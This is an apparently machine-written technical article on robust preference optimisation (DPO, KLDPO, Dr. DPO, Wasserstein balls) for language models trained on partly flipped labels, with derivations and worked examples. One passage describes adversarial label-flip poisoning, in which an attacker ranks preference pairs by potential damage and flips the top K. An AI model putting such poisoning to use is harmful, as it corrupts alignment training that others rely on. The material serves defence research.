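# Distributionally robust preference optimisation with corrupted labels: KL and Wasserstein ambiguity sets

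## Preference pairs, wrong labels and ambiguity sets

Distributionally robust preference optimisation is a family of methods for training language models on judgements about which of two answers is better, when some of those judgements may be wrong or may differ from what later users want. Ordinary training fits the model to the collected judgements as they stand. A robust method considers a set of distributions near the collected data and trains on whichever one gives the model the highest loss or, in some versions, the lowest. Most of these methods measure nearness with either Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence or Wasserstein distance.

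### From a preference pair to a training loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that records which answer an annotator preferred. Public collections hold thousands of pairs. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a collection of 40,476.

Most work on such data assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and the probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between the scores:

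p = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

An annotator is equally likely to choose either answer when their rewards are equal, and chooses the higher-reward answer about 90% of the time when the rewards differ by 2.2. Even a careful annotator will therefore sometimes choose the lower-reward answer. Under the model, these choices are ordinary variation in human preference.

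The older way to use these labels, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to them. It then trains the language model (the "policy") to earn high reward without drifting far from a frozen starting copy (the "reference"). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, drops the separate reward model. The derivation is short, and Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out. The policy that best trades reward against drift gives each answer its reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt. Here β sets the price of drifting. Solving for r gives β times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability, plus a term that both answers share and that cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What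 remains is the margin:

M = β × [log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the other answer].

The policy therefore implies a probability σ(M) for the recorded label, and DPO minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

φ(M) = log(1 + exp(−M)).

Suppose β = 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer from −45 under the reference to −40 and lowered that of the other answer from −47 to −52. The log-ratios are +5 and −5, so their difference is 10 and the margin M is 1. The policy gives the label a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the label is swapped and nothing else changes, the margin becomes −1 and the loss 1.31. The weight on the pair's gradient, σ(−M), rises from 0.27 to 0.73. A wrong label on a pair that the policy already ranks correctly therefore produces a gradient almost three times as large as the correct label would, in the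 opposite direction.

### How labels go wrong

A corrupted, or flipped, label marks the worse answer in a pair as the better one. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, call this pairwise noise to distinguish it from pointwise noise, which is poor text in the data.

Many flipped labels are simple mistakes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) attributes such mistakes to lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and administrators' errors, and Xu, Vemuri and colleagues add fatigue and lack of expertise. Some interfaces also force annotators to choose between equally good answers, as Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, so the label on a tie is arbitrary. Biases are worse than simple mistakes in one respect, because they do not cancel out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement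 Learning* (2026) lists preferences for long answers and for fluent but false ones, as well as annotators' standards that drift over time.

AI judges now do much of this labelling, and they also make errors. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), the judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 81.3% of 400 comparisons of dementia-care dialogue. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports 72.0% agreement on the persuasiveness of arguments. Pairs of human raters in that study agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time, so the remaining 28% can't be read as the judge's error rate.

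Finally, someone may corrupt the labels on purpose. An attacker can do this by swapping labels on existing pairs, without writing any new text.

### Disagreement and error

How often are labels wrong? Researchers can rarely check a label against the truth, so they mostly measure disagreement, which is a different thing.

The most detailed study is *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which recovered the individual votes behind two datasets. Annotators diverged on which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and in 24% of those in HelpSteer2, where three to five did. These counts leave out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. The researchers then coded a sample of the divergent pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44%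 in HelpSteer2. Vague prompts accounted for 20% and 22%, and factual or other errors in the answers, which one annotator may catch and another miss, for 14% and 24%.

That last category is the closest in the taxonomy to a wrong label. Multiplying the rates gives a rough estimate that it affects between 5% and 6% of all pairs in either dataset, far below the overall rates of disagreement. The estimate cannot include mistakes that all annotators shared.

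Annotator agreement also varies widely between datasets. MultiPref has a quadratic-weighted Cohen's κ of 0.27 and HelpSteer2 has 0.39, while *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs. Filtering explains some of the spread in figures like these. For example, the public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the samples with the most disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues put back.

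A person can also disagree with themselves, which differences of taste between people cannot explain. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one annotator had scored two near-identical items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found this in 19.9% of candidate pairs in the PRISM dataset and 35.7% in the PluriHarms dataset. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem, because four of its seven prompt pairs differed in substance. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, about 29% of the scores still moved by more than 15 points. These are scores for single items, so they do not convert directly into a rate of flipped preference labels.

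Some disagreement would remain however careful the annotators were. The clinicians in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) judged AI answers differently because they held different clinical philosophies. If annotators of one school label the training data and patients of another use the model, the model disappoints those patients even though the labels are correct. This genuine difference between the preferences in the training data and those of later users is called preference shift. It needs a different remedy from label errors, because a wrong label ought to have less influence on the policy, while a sincere minority view may deserve more influence than its share of the data gives it.

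A single label is not enough to tell whether it was flipped or faithful. Luo and colleagues prove that if an observer knows the true margin M of a comparison exactly and initially considers a flip and a faithful label equally likely, the lowest error rate they can achieve from one annotation is 1 / (1 + exp(|M|)). This rate is 10% when the true margin is 2.2, 27% when it is 1, and 50%, no better than guessing, when it is zero.

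### Three models of noise

To prove or test anything about wrong labels, researchers have to say how the flips arise, and they use three main assumptions.

In the simplest noise model, every label flips independently with the same probability ε, the flip rate. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) adopts this model with ε below one half. Most experimenters also use it because it is easy to simulate. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, swaps the two answers of each training pair with a set probability between 0 and 0.30, and gives every competing method the same corrupted data.

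Uniform flips have a tidy effect. If the true probability of preferring answer 1 is p, a recorded label favours answer 1 either because the annotator preferred it and the label survived, or because the annotator preferred answer 2 and the label flipped:

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = p(1 − 2ε) + ε.

Let q be this probability. Averaged over many labels for the same comparison, the DPO loss is qφ(M) + (1 − q)φ(−M). Its derivative is σ(M) − q, so the ideal margin satisfies σ(M) = q, which gives M = log(q / (1 − q)). With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, q is 0.74, and the ideal margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The ideal margin keeps its sign because q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so q stays on the same side of ½ as p when ε < ½.

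The shrinkage is uneven. At the same flip rate, a comparison with p = 0.6 keeps about 60% of its margin (0.41 becomes 0.24), while one with p = 0.99 keeps less than a third (4.60 becomes 1.35). The ideal margin cannot exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 here, however obvious the better answer is. Under uniform noise, plain DPO therefore underestimates the margin most on the clearest comparisons, though it still ranks the two answers correctly. These results describe the ideal case of unlimited labels. A real dataset often has one label per pair, and a large network can memorise the wrong labels.

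When more than half of the labels are wrong, the sign of the preference signal reverses. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found error rates this high in human labels for two simulated robot-hand datasets, where 60% and 55% of the labels contradicted the tasks' actual reward.

Real flips are probably not uniform. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) let the flip probability depend on the comparison, so that ε becomes ε(x) in the formula above. They estimate it from features such as answer length, on the grounds that long answers tire annotators. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) creates this kind of noise artificially by flipping labels according to length, which plants a "shorter is better" rule in the data. There is also some evidence of patterned noise in real annotations. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent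 half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did, so their noise leans in one direction.

This case is dangerous because a modest average flip rate can hide reversed preferences. If 15% of comparisons have a flip rate of 0.6 and the rest have a rate of 0.01, the overall rate is just under 10%. Yet on that 15%, a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.42, and the ideal DPO margin falls from 2.20 to −0.32. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only increase the policy's confidence in the wrong answer.

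The harshest assumption is that an adversary chooses which labels are wrong. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) allow an attacker to flip the labels of any set of up to K pairs. Their analysis covers log-linear policies, in which an answer's log-probability is a linear function of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. Let v be the difference between the feature vectors of the two answers. A correct label contributes a gradient of −βσ(−M)v and a flipped one +βσ(M)v. Since σ(M) and σ(−M) add up to one, the flip shifts the gradient by βv throughout training. An attacker can therefore rank all the pairs by potential damage before training begins and flip the top K, which makes the flip rate a poor guide to the harm.

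### Ambiguity sets

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does not model the flips directly. It starts from a nominal distribution, in practice the observed data with weight 1/n on each of n pairs, and draws a ball around it. The ball, called an ambiguity set or uncertainty set, contains every distribution Q within a distance ρ of the nominal one; ρ is the radius. The worst-case loss of a policy is the largest expected loss over the set:

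max E_Q[φ(M)] over all Q within distance ρ.

DRO normally means choosing the policy that minimises the worst-case loss, which is the largest expected loss over the ambiguity set. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the favourable-case loss, the smallest expected loss over the same set. At ρ = 0 both reduce to plain DPO. A method's published name does not always make clear which loss it uses. Dr. DPO, from Wu and colleagues, is described as worst-case but uses a favourable-case loss, while KLDPO, from Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, uses a worst-case loss.

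The choice of distance decides what the ball contains. The KL divergence of Q from the nominal distribution P is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(z) log(Q(z) / P(z)),

summed over the possible data points z. If Q puts any weight at all on a point where P has none, the divergence is infinite.

Wasserstein distance measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. It depends on a ground cost, which assigns a number to changing one data point into another. The distance is the lowest total cost of any plan for moving the mass. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use this definition with a separate cost for flipping a label. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example of how it differs from KL divergence. If two distributions each have all their mass at a single point, and the two points are different, the KL divergence between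 them is infinite however close the points are, while the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the points.

As an example with preference labels, suppose a dataset has three pairs, A, B and C, on which the current policy has margins of 2, 1 and −1, giving losses of 0.13, 0.31 and 1.31. The transport cost is 1 for flipping a label and 2 for changing one comparison into another, together with its label.

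| Distribution | Weights on A, B, C | Average loss | KL divergence from the data | Wasserstein distance from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed data | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| More weight on C | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.059 | 0.33 |
| Less weight on C | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.044 | 0.27 |
| C with its label flipped | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.25 | infinite | 0.33 |

A KL ball of radius 0.06 contains both reweighted distributions. A worst-case loss moves weight towards C, the pair on which the policy contradicts the label, and a favourable-case loss moves weight away from it. Extra weight on C helps if its label is correct and the policy has yet to learn it, but amplifies the mistake if the label is flipped.

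No KL ball of any radius contains the last row, because a KL ball contains only reweightings of comparisons that occur in the data, and the relabelled version of C does not occur there. If C's label is wrong, the clean dataset is therefore outside every KL ball around the corrupted one. This would not apply if the nominal distribution included each comparison with both labels, but datasets usually have one label per pair. A Wasserstein ball of radius 1/3 does contain the relabelled data. It also contains distributions that change the text of prompts and answers, to an extent that depends on the ground cost of those changes. WDPO, the Wasserstein counterpart of KLDPO, uses a ball of this type over whole comparisons. Which distributions the ball contains depends heavily on the ground cost of flipping a label. If that cost rises from 1 to 100 in the example, a ball of the same radius allows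 only 1% of pair C's weight to be relabelled.

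## KL ambiguity sets: two losses that weight pairs in opposite ways

Every distribution in a KL ball around the data reweights the observed pairs, so finding the worst one means choosing a weight for each pair. The solution is an exponential formula, which KLDPO and Dr. DPO use with opposite signs.

### The worst weights in the ball

Let ℓᵢ = φ(Mᵢ) be the DPO loss on pair i, and let Qᵢ be the probability that a distribution Q gives to that pair. The data give every pair 1/n. The worst distribution within radius ρ solves this problem:

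maximise Σ Qᵢℓᵢ, subject to Σ Qᵢ log(nQᵢ) ≤ ρ and Σ Qᵢ = 1.

Xu and colleagues solve it with Lagrange multipliers. This technique turns each constraint into a price: λ for a unit of KL divergence and μ for a unit of total probability. The objective becomes

Σ Qᵢℓᵢ + λ[ρ − Σ Qᵢ log(nQᵢ)] + μ[1 − Σ Qᵢ].

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each Qᵢ is zero:

ℓᵢ − λ[log(nQᵢ) + 1] − μ = 0, so Qᵢ = (1/n) exp((ℓᵢ − μ − λ)/λ).

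Since μ is the same for every pair, it only fixes the total at one, and the solution simplifies to

Qᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/λ).

The weight on a pair therefore grows exponentially with its loss. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) credits the formula to a 2013 paper by Hu and Hong. The radius determines λ, which behaves like a temperature. When the radius is small, λ is high and the weights are nearly equal. As the radius grows, λ falls and more weight shifts to the pairs with the highest losses.

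Substituting the weights back into the objective gives the worst-case loss itself:

λρ + λ log[(1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/λ)], at the λ ≥ 0 that makes this expression smallest.

This is the dual form of the problem. It replaces a search over n weights with a search over the single number λ.

The three pairs from the previous section have losses of 0.13, 0.31 and 1.31. At radius 0.06, the formula gives λ = 1.57 and weights of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.50, and the average loss rises from 0.58 to 0.77. If the radius reaches log 3, about 1.10, the ball contains the distribution that puts all the weight on the third pair, and λ falls to zero. For n pairs with a single highest loss, this happens at a radius of log n. Xu and colleagues set this case aside because it needs an unreasonably large ball.

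The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that, for a linear loss and normally distributed data, exponential weighting shifts the mean and leaves the covariance unchanged. If the losses are normal with variance V, the weighting therefore raises the average loss by V/λ, at a divergence of V/(2λ²). Setting this divergence equal to the radius ρ gives λ = √(V/(2ρ)). This rule is approximate for other distributions. In the three-pair example it gives λ = 1.50.

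### One formula, two signs

KLDPO fixes λ in advance at a temperature τ. The term τρ then does not depend on the policy, so it drops out, leaving

KLDPO loss = τ log[mean of exp(ℓᵢ/τ)], with weights proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/τ).

For the favourable-case loss, minimising the expected value of ℓ over the ball is the same as maximising that of −ℓ, so the derivation goes through with −ℓᵢ in place of ℓᵢ. With the temperature fixed at β', the result is the loss of Wu and colleagues:

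Dr. DPO loss = −β' log[mean of exp(−ℓᵢ/β')], with weights proportional to exp(−ℓᵢ/β').

In the three-pair example, the favourable weights at radius 0.06 are 0.44, 0.38 and 0.18, which give an average loss of 0.41. The expected loss over the ball therefore ranges from 0.41 to 0.77.

In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) write the two losses as a single expression with a ± sign. They recommend the plus version, which they call pessimistic, for guarding against a shift between training and deployment, and the minus version, which they call optimistic, for contamination that happened before training and that the learner could in principle correct. By this standard, Dr. DPO has the right sign for flipped labels, and KLDPO has the right sign for preference shift, the problem Xu and colleagues set out to solve.

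Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe Dr. DPO as "optimizing against the worst-case pairwise scenarios". Their equation 6 is the usual worst-case loss. Equation 11, which defines Dr. DPO, keeps the maximum but applies it to h = log σ(M), the log-likelihood of the label, which is the loss with its sign reversed. Maximising the log-likelihood over the ball minimises the loss, so equation 11 gives the best case. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also derives Dr. DPO as the supremum of the log-likelihood over a KL ball.

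The appendix has a second sign problem. The Lagrangian that Wu and colleagues print adds the divergence term, but a maximisation has to subtract it. The stationary point of the printed Lagrangian would have weights proportional to exp(−h/β'), which are KLDPO's weights. The next line has exp(h/β') instead, as equation 11 requires, and the published loss, gradient and code all match that line. The method therefore reduces the influence of incorrect pairs, as its designers intended, although their description of it is wrong.

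The description matters because worst-case and favourable-case losses give different guarantees. If a policy has a low worst-case loss, its loss is at least as low under every distribution in the ball. A low favourable-case loss guarantees this only under the most favourable distribution, and the policy could do badly under the others.

### Two pairs, weighted both ways

Wu and colleagues illustrate Dr. DPO with two pairs, the second of which has a flipped label. The pairs' log-likelihoods are −0.1 and −1.0, so their losses are 0.1 and 1.0. The table shows how each loss weights the pairs. The weights average to one, and the gradient column shows each weight multiplied by σ(−M), the factor that DPO already applies.

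| Loss | Weights on the two pairs | Size of gradient with respect to M |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1, 1 | 0.095, 0.632 |
| Dr. DPO, β' = 1 | 1.42, 0.58 | 0.135, 0.365 |
| Dr. DPO, β' = 0.1 | 2.00, 0.0002 | 0.190, 0.0002 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.58, 1.42 | 0.055, 0.899 |
| KLDPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.0002, 2.00 | 0.00002, 1.264 |

At equal temperatures, KLDPO's weights are Dr. DPO's in reverse order. At a temperature of 0.1, Dr. DPO gives nearly all the weight to the plausible pair, while KLDPO gives it to the flipped pair. Wu and colleagues calculate a total log-likelihood of −0.2 with weights at β' = 0.1 and −1.1 without weights. They note that −0.2 is greater, but still call these weights a worst-case distribution. A greater log-likelihood means a lower loss, so their example shows the favourable case.

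The gradient column also shows that the default setting is mild. At β' = 1, which Wu and colleagues recommend, the flipped pair's gradient is still 2.7 times as large as the correct pair's. The ratio is 6.6 for DPO and 16 for KLDPO at τ = 1.

Since exp(−ℓ) = σ(M), one can write all these gradients in terms of the probability s = σ(M) that the policy gives the label. Apart from a factor common to the whole batch, a pair's gradient has the size

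- DPO: 1 − s
- Dr. DPO: s^(1/β') × (1 − s)
- KLDPO: s^(−1/τ) × (1 − s).

As the margin M decreases, DPO's factor levels off at 1. Dr. DPO's factor rises to a peak at M = log(1/β') and then falls towards zero. With β' = 1, the peak is at a margin of zero, and a pair with a margin of −5 has 2.7% of the peak influence. KLDPO's factor keeps growing. At τ = 1 it equals exp(−M), so the same pair has 148 times the influence of a pair with a margin of zero.

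At a temperature of one, Dr. DPO maximises the average probability of the labels, whereas DPO maximises their average log-probability. At the same temperature, KLDPO minimises log(1 + mean of exp(−M)), which has the same minimiser as the exponential loss used in the boosting algorithm AdaBoost.

Suppose a policy has learnt to rank every comparison correctly with a margin of 2, but 10% of the labels are flipped. The flipped pairs have margins of −2 and supply 45% of the total gradient under DPO, 86% under KLDPO with τ = 1, and 10% under Dr. DPO with β' = 1. KLDPO would therefore start pulling the margins back down.

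If the 10% were instead correct labels on a kind of request that the policy had not yet learnt to handle, every number would stay the same. KLDPO would then be putting 86% of its weight where the policy needs it, and Dr. DPO would be giving these requests too little. Neither loss distinguishes the two cases, because both weight a pair only by the policy's disagreement with its label. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the possibility of systematically wrong labels among the limitations of worst-case DPO, which arises because the loss gives wrong labels the same extra weight as correct labels the policy has yet to learn.

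### The margins that each loss aims for

This section compares what each loss would converge to with unlimited data. As the previous section showed, DPO would converge to an ideal margin of log(q / (1 − q)), or logit(q) for short, where q is the share of a comparison's recorded labels that favour answer 1.

For Dr. DPO, the logarithm in the loss does not affect where the minimum lies, so the task is to maximise the average of σ(M)^(1/β'). With a = 1/β' and s = σ(M), that average is

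q sᵃ + (1 − q)(1 − s)ᵃ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives (s / (1 − s))^(1 − a) = q / (1 − q). Since log(s / (1 − s)) is M, this means (1 − a)M = logit(q). For KLDPO the task is to minimise the average of σ(M)^(−1/τ), and the same steps apply with −1/τ in place of a. The ideal margins are therefore

- DPO: logit(q)
- KLDPO: τ/(τ + 1) × logit(q)
- Dr. DPO, if β' > 1: β'/(β' − 1) × logit(q).

With q = 0.8, the target margin is 1.39 for DPO, 0.69 for KLDPO with τ = 1, and 2.77 for Dr. DPO with β' = 2. If the policy can set each margin independently, the formulas apply to each comparison in a dataset separately, because the averages split into one term per comparison.

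At β' = 1, Wu and colleagues' default, Dr. DPO has no finite optimum. The objective is then linear in s and rises all the way to s = 1 if q is above one half, so the optimal margin is infinite for every comparison with a majority. In practice, training stops long before that. After one epoch with 40% of labels flipped, their Dr. DPO policy was slightly closer to the reference than their DPO policy, with KL divergences of 7.96 and 8.32 respectively.

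When β' is below 1, the objective curves upwards and has a local optimum at each end. With β' = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the dividing line is at a margin of −1.39. Dr. DPO moves margins above this line towards +∞, which is the correct direction, but moves margins below it towards −∞, treating the 80% majority of labels as noise. Training starts at a margin of zero, above the line, but updates from other pairs can push a comparison's margin below it.

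Uniform flips shrink DPO's margins, and Dr. DPO widens them again. The table uses a flip rate of ε = 0.2 to check whether any choice of β' makes the two effects cancel exactly, with p as the true probability of preferring answer 1.

| p | Clean margin | DPO | KLDPO, τ = 1 | Dr. DPO, β' = 2 | β' that restores the clean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 2.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 2.37 |
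| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 2.09 | 1.91 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.67 | 2.70 | 1.42 |

No single β' works for every pair, because the required value falls from 1/(2ε), or 2.5 here, for near-ties towards 1 for the most obvious comparisons. A value of 2 comes fairly close in the middle of the range, overshooting the correct margin at p = 0.7 and undershooting it at p = 0.9, but on clean data it would double every margin. The right β' also depends on the flip rate. For p = 0.9 it is 3.23 at ε = 0.1 and 1.17 at ε = 0.4, which fits Wu and colleagues' observation that the best β' falls as they flip more labels. They present Dr. DPO's not needing an explicit noise estimate as an advantage over earlier methods, but a good choice of β' includes such an estimate implicitly.

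Each loss multiplies every ideal margin by a constant, and the margin is β times a difference of log-ratios, so changing β in plain DPO would produce the same ideal policy. Dr. DPO with β' = 2 is equivalent in this sense to DPO with half the β, and KLDPO with τ = 1 to DPO with twice the β. Neither loss changes which answer is preferred. Hanselle and colleagues cite a related 2018 result by Hu and others, that worst-case training over divergence balls of this type reduces to ordinary training under classification losses.

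If flips reverse the majority on some comparisons, neither loss can restore it. In the previous section's example of patterned noise, q was 0.42 on the affected comparisons and DPO's ideal margin was −0.32. KLDPO with τ = 1 shrinks this wrong-signed margin to −0.16, while Dr. DPO with β' = 2 enlarges it to −0.65. Dr. DPO therefore does more harm here, although it adjusts margins in the direction that would normally correct for flipped labels.

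Any advantage over a well-tuned DPO must therefore come from factors this calculation leaves out. Most datasets have one label per pair, so q is 0 or 1 and the ideal margin is infinite under all three losses. The losses still differ in which pairs they fit first, and because a network shares its parameters across pairs, the early pairs influence its predictions on the rest. Dr. DPO can then learn a general pattern from the plausible majority and start to largely ignore the exceptions before it has memorised them. This is probably the main source of its gains, and it depends on the policy getting the majority right early.

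### Fixed temperatures and small batches

The practical algorithms depart from the derivation by fixing the temperature instead of the radius and by computing the weights within each minibatch instead of over the whole dataset.

With a fixed temperature, the radius changes during training. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so every margin is zero, every loss is 0.69 and all the weights are equal. The first update under KLDPO or Dr. DPO is therefore identical to DPO's, and the implied radius is zero. As the losses spread out, the radius grows roughly as V/(2τ²), where V is their variance. The level of protection at a fixed setting such as τ = 0.1 therefore depends on how much the losses vary.

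The strength of the weighting also depends on β. Flipping a label changes the loss on a pair from φ(M) to φ(−M), a difference of exactly M. Before normalisation, a flip therefore multiplies the pair's weight by exp(M/τ) in KLDPO and by exp(−M/β') in Dr. DPO. Wu and colleagues use β = 0.1 and β' = 1. With these values, if the log-ratios of the two answers differ by 10, the margin is 1 and Dr. DPO gives a flipped label 37% of the weight of a correct one.

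Xu and colleagues use β = 0.01 in their experiments with Llama models, so the same log-ratios give a margin of 0.1. At τ = 0.1, a flipped label would get 2.7 times the weight of a correct one. At τ = 0.005, which they use for their larger models, the ratio is exp(20), or about 485 million, and the pair with the highest loss gets almost all of the batch's weight. The margin formula implies that KLDPO in this setting has the same ideal policy as DPO with β multiplied by 201, so comparing the two methods at the same nominal β partly compares strong regularisation with weak.

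Batch size matters because each pair is weighted relative to the others in its batch. With a single pair, the mean has one term, so the exponential and the logarithm cancel and both losses reduce to DPO exactly. Two labels per batch are enough to change the ideal margins, which are shown below for a repeated comparison with q = 0.8 and a temperature of 1.

| Labels per batch | Dr. DPO | KLDPO |
|---|---|---|
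| 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 2.77 | 0.98 |
| Whole dataset | unbounded | 0.69 |

The same temperature thus defines a different objective at each batch size. Wu and colleagues implement Dr. DPO with one extra line of code, which averages exp(−ℓ/β') over the batch, and they report a batch size of 64 for fine-tuning. When a batch is split across several processors, each one averages over only its own pairs unless the programmer adds communication between them.

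Xu and colleagues ran into this problem with KLDPO. A handful of pairs per processor made the weights very noisy, so they collect the losses from all processors before computing the weights. Full batches have 64 pairs in the smaller experiments and 128 in the larger ones.

KLDPO's pseudocode also doesn't specify whether to differentiate through the weights. It multiplies each loss by its weight, adds the results and takes the gradient, which matches the derivation only if the program treats the weights as constants. Differentiating through them multiplies each pair's contribution by 1 + (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)/τ, where ℓ̄ is the weighted average loss. This factor is negative for any pair whose loss is more than τ below ℓ̄, so training would push the policy away from the labels it already fits best. Dr. DPO's code avoids this because it differentiates the logarithm of the mean directly.

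Wang and colleagues instead apply Dr. DPO separately to each question's pairs, so a pair's weight depends on the other pairs for the same question. They use no human labels. A model answers each question 32 times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Answers that agree with it become the preferred halves of preference pairs, and the others become the rejected halves. A narrow majority might change if the model answered again, so the researchers set each question's temperature in proportion to the majority's share of the vote. A narrow majority gets a low temperature, which concentrates the weight on pairs that the policy already ranks as labelled. The researchers prove that lowering the temperature lowers an upper bound on the size of the update.

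This helps only with unstable majorities. A confident but wrong majority gets a high temperature and nearly equal weights, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. The reference at each step is also the policy that has just produced the answers, so all margins are zero at the first gradient update, and the temperature can affect training only if the step includes further updates. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the variable temperature scored 73.3% on MATH500 against 72.3% for a constant one. The gain was larger on the AMC mathematics benchmark, at 45.8% against 42.0%, but that set has only 83 problems.

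### Is DPO itself a robust method?

Wu and colleagues make a separate claim about plain DPO: that it is already robust to pointwise noise, meaning low-quality answers. Their argument starts from the reinforcement-learning problem behind DPO, written with a constraint instead of a penalty:

maximise the expected reward of answers drawn from π, subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ η.

This is a maximum over a KL ball centred on the reference policy. The solution, which DPO's derivation also uses, has the exponential form derived above, with reward in place of loss and β in place of λ. Wu and colleagues conclude that DPO optimises for a worst-case distribution and that β encodes the radius. They quote a lemma that β = √(V/(2η)), where V is the variance of the reward under the reference policy. This is the rule of thumb from the normal case and is approximate in general, but it correctly implies that a smaller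 β corresponds to a larger ball.

The mathematics is the same, but the DRO interpretation does not carry over. In DRO, the maximum is over distributions of data that the learner might face and cannot control, and it makes the learner's problem harder. Here π is the learner's own policy, chosen to maximise reward. An appendix to the paper acknowledges that the maximisation is "here aiming for maximal reward". The problem does not protect the policy against a bad distribution of answers. A robust version would have to minimise the reward over some set before the policy maximised it.

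The experiments are narrower than the claim, because Wu and colleagues put low-quality answers only into the supervised fine-tuning data for the reference model and left the preference pairs unchanged. For IMDB film reviews, the poor answers came from a GPT-2 model without fine-tuning. For Anthropic's HH dialogues, they fine-tuned on rejected answers in place of preferred ones. With β = 0.1 on IMDB, the policy that started from the poor reference earned clearly less reward than the one that started from a better reference, until its KL divergence from the reference passed 10. Beyond that, the two policies earned about the same. When all the fine-tuning data were poor, β = 0.01 worked better than 0.1. On HH, the best β fell as the share of rejected answers rose.

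These results support lowering β when the reference is bad. They don't require a robust reading of DPO, because β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference, and a bad reference is worth moving away from. Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad answer, with rewards that differ by 1. If the reference produces the good answer half the time, the optimal policy produces it 88% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99% at β = 0.2. If the reference produces it only 10% of the time, the figures are 45% and 94%. Lowering β therefore adds 49 percentage points with the poor reference, compared with 11 with the better one.

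All of this assumes that the reward favours the better response, an assumption that flipped labels undermine. When Wu and colleagues flipped 40% of the IMDB labels, lowering β did not restore DPO to the performance it had with clean labels. A lower β lets the policy move further from the reference on every pair, including mislabelled ones.

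## Wasserstein ambiguity sets over whole comparisons

A Wasserstein ball can contain distributions that give probability to comparisons and labels absent from the data. The adversary is an imaginary opponent that picks the worst distribution in the ball, and the ground cost determines which of these comparisons and labels it can use.

### What the ground cost permits

Xu and colleagues define WDPO's ball for a general metric d over whole comparisons, labels included, so they do not fix the price of flipping a label. A simple way to set one comes from logistic regression. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, add a fixed price κ for changing the label to the distance between the feature vectors:

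d = ‖v − v′‖ + κ × (1 if the labels differ, 0 if they match).

For preference data, v is a vector that represents the comparison, such as an embedding of its text. If κ is infinite, the adversary can only move comparisons in the embedding space. If the transport cost of moving them is infinite instead, it can only flip labels, as in the label-only methods. When both costs are finite, the adversary uses its budget on the changes that raise the loss most per unit of transport cost.

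For Wasserstein distance of order 1, the radius limits the average of d over the dataset. With κ = 1 and a radius of 0.1, the adversary can flip 10% of the labels, move every comparison by 0.1, or move 1% of the comparisons by 10. WDPO's algorithm uses order 2, which averages d² and takes the square root, giving large changes more weight. The same radius then allows flips on only 1% of the pairs.

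Zhu and colleagues say that domain knowledge enters through the ground cost, and they count how well it is specified among the factors that decide whether a method succeeds. Here the difficult part is choosing κ, because there is no natural way to convert a wrong label into a distance in an embedding space.

### The duality formula

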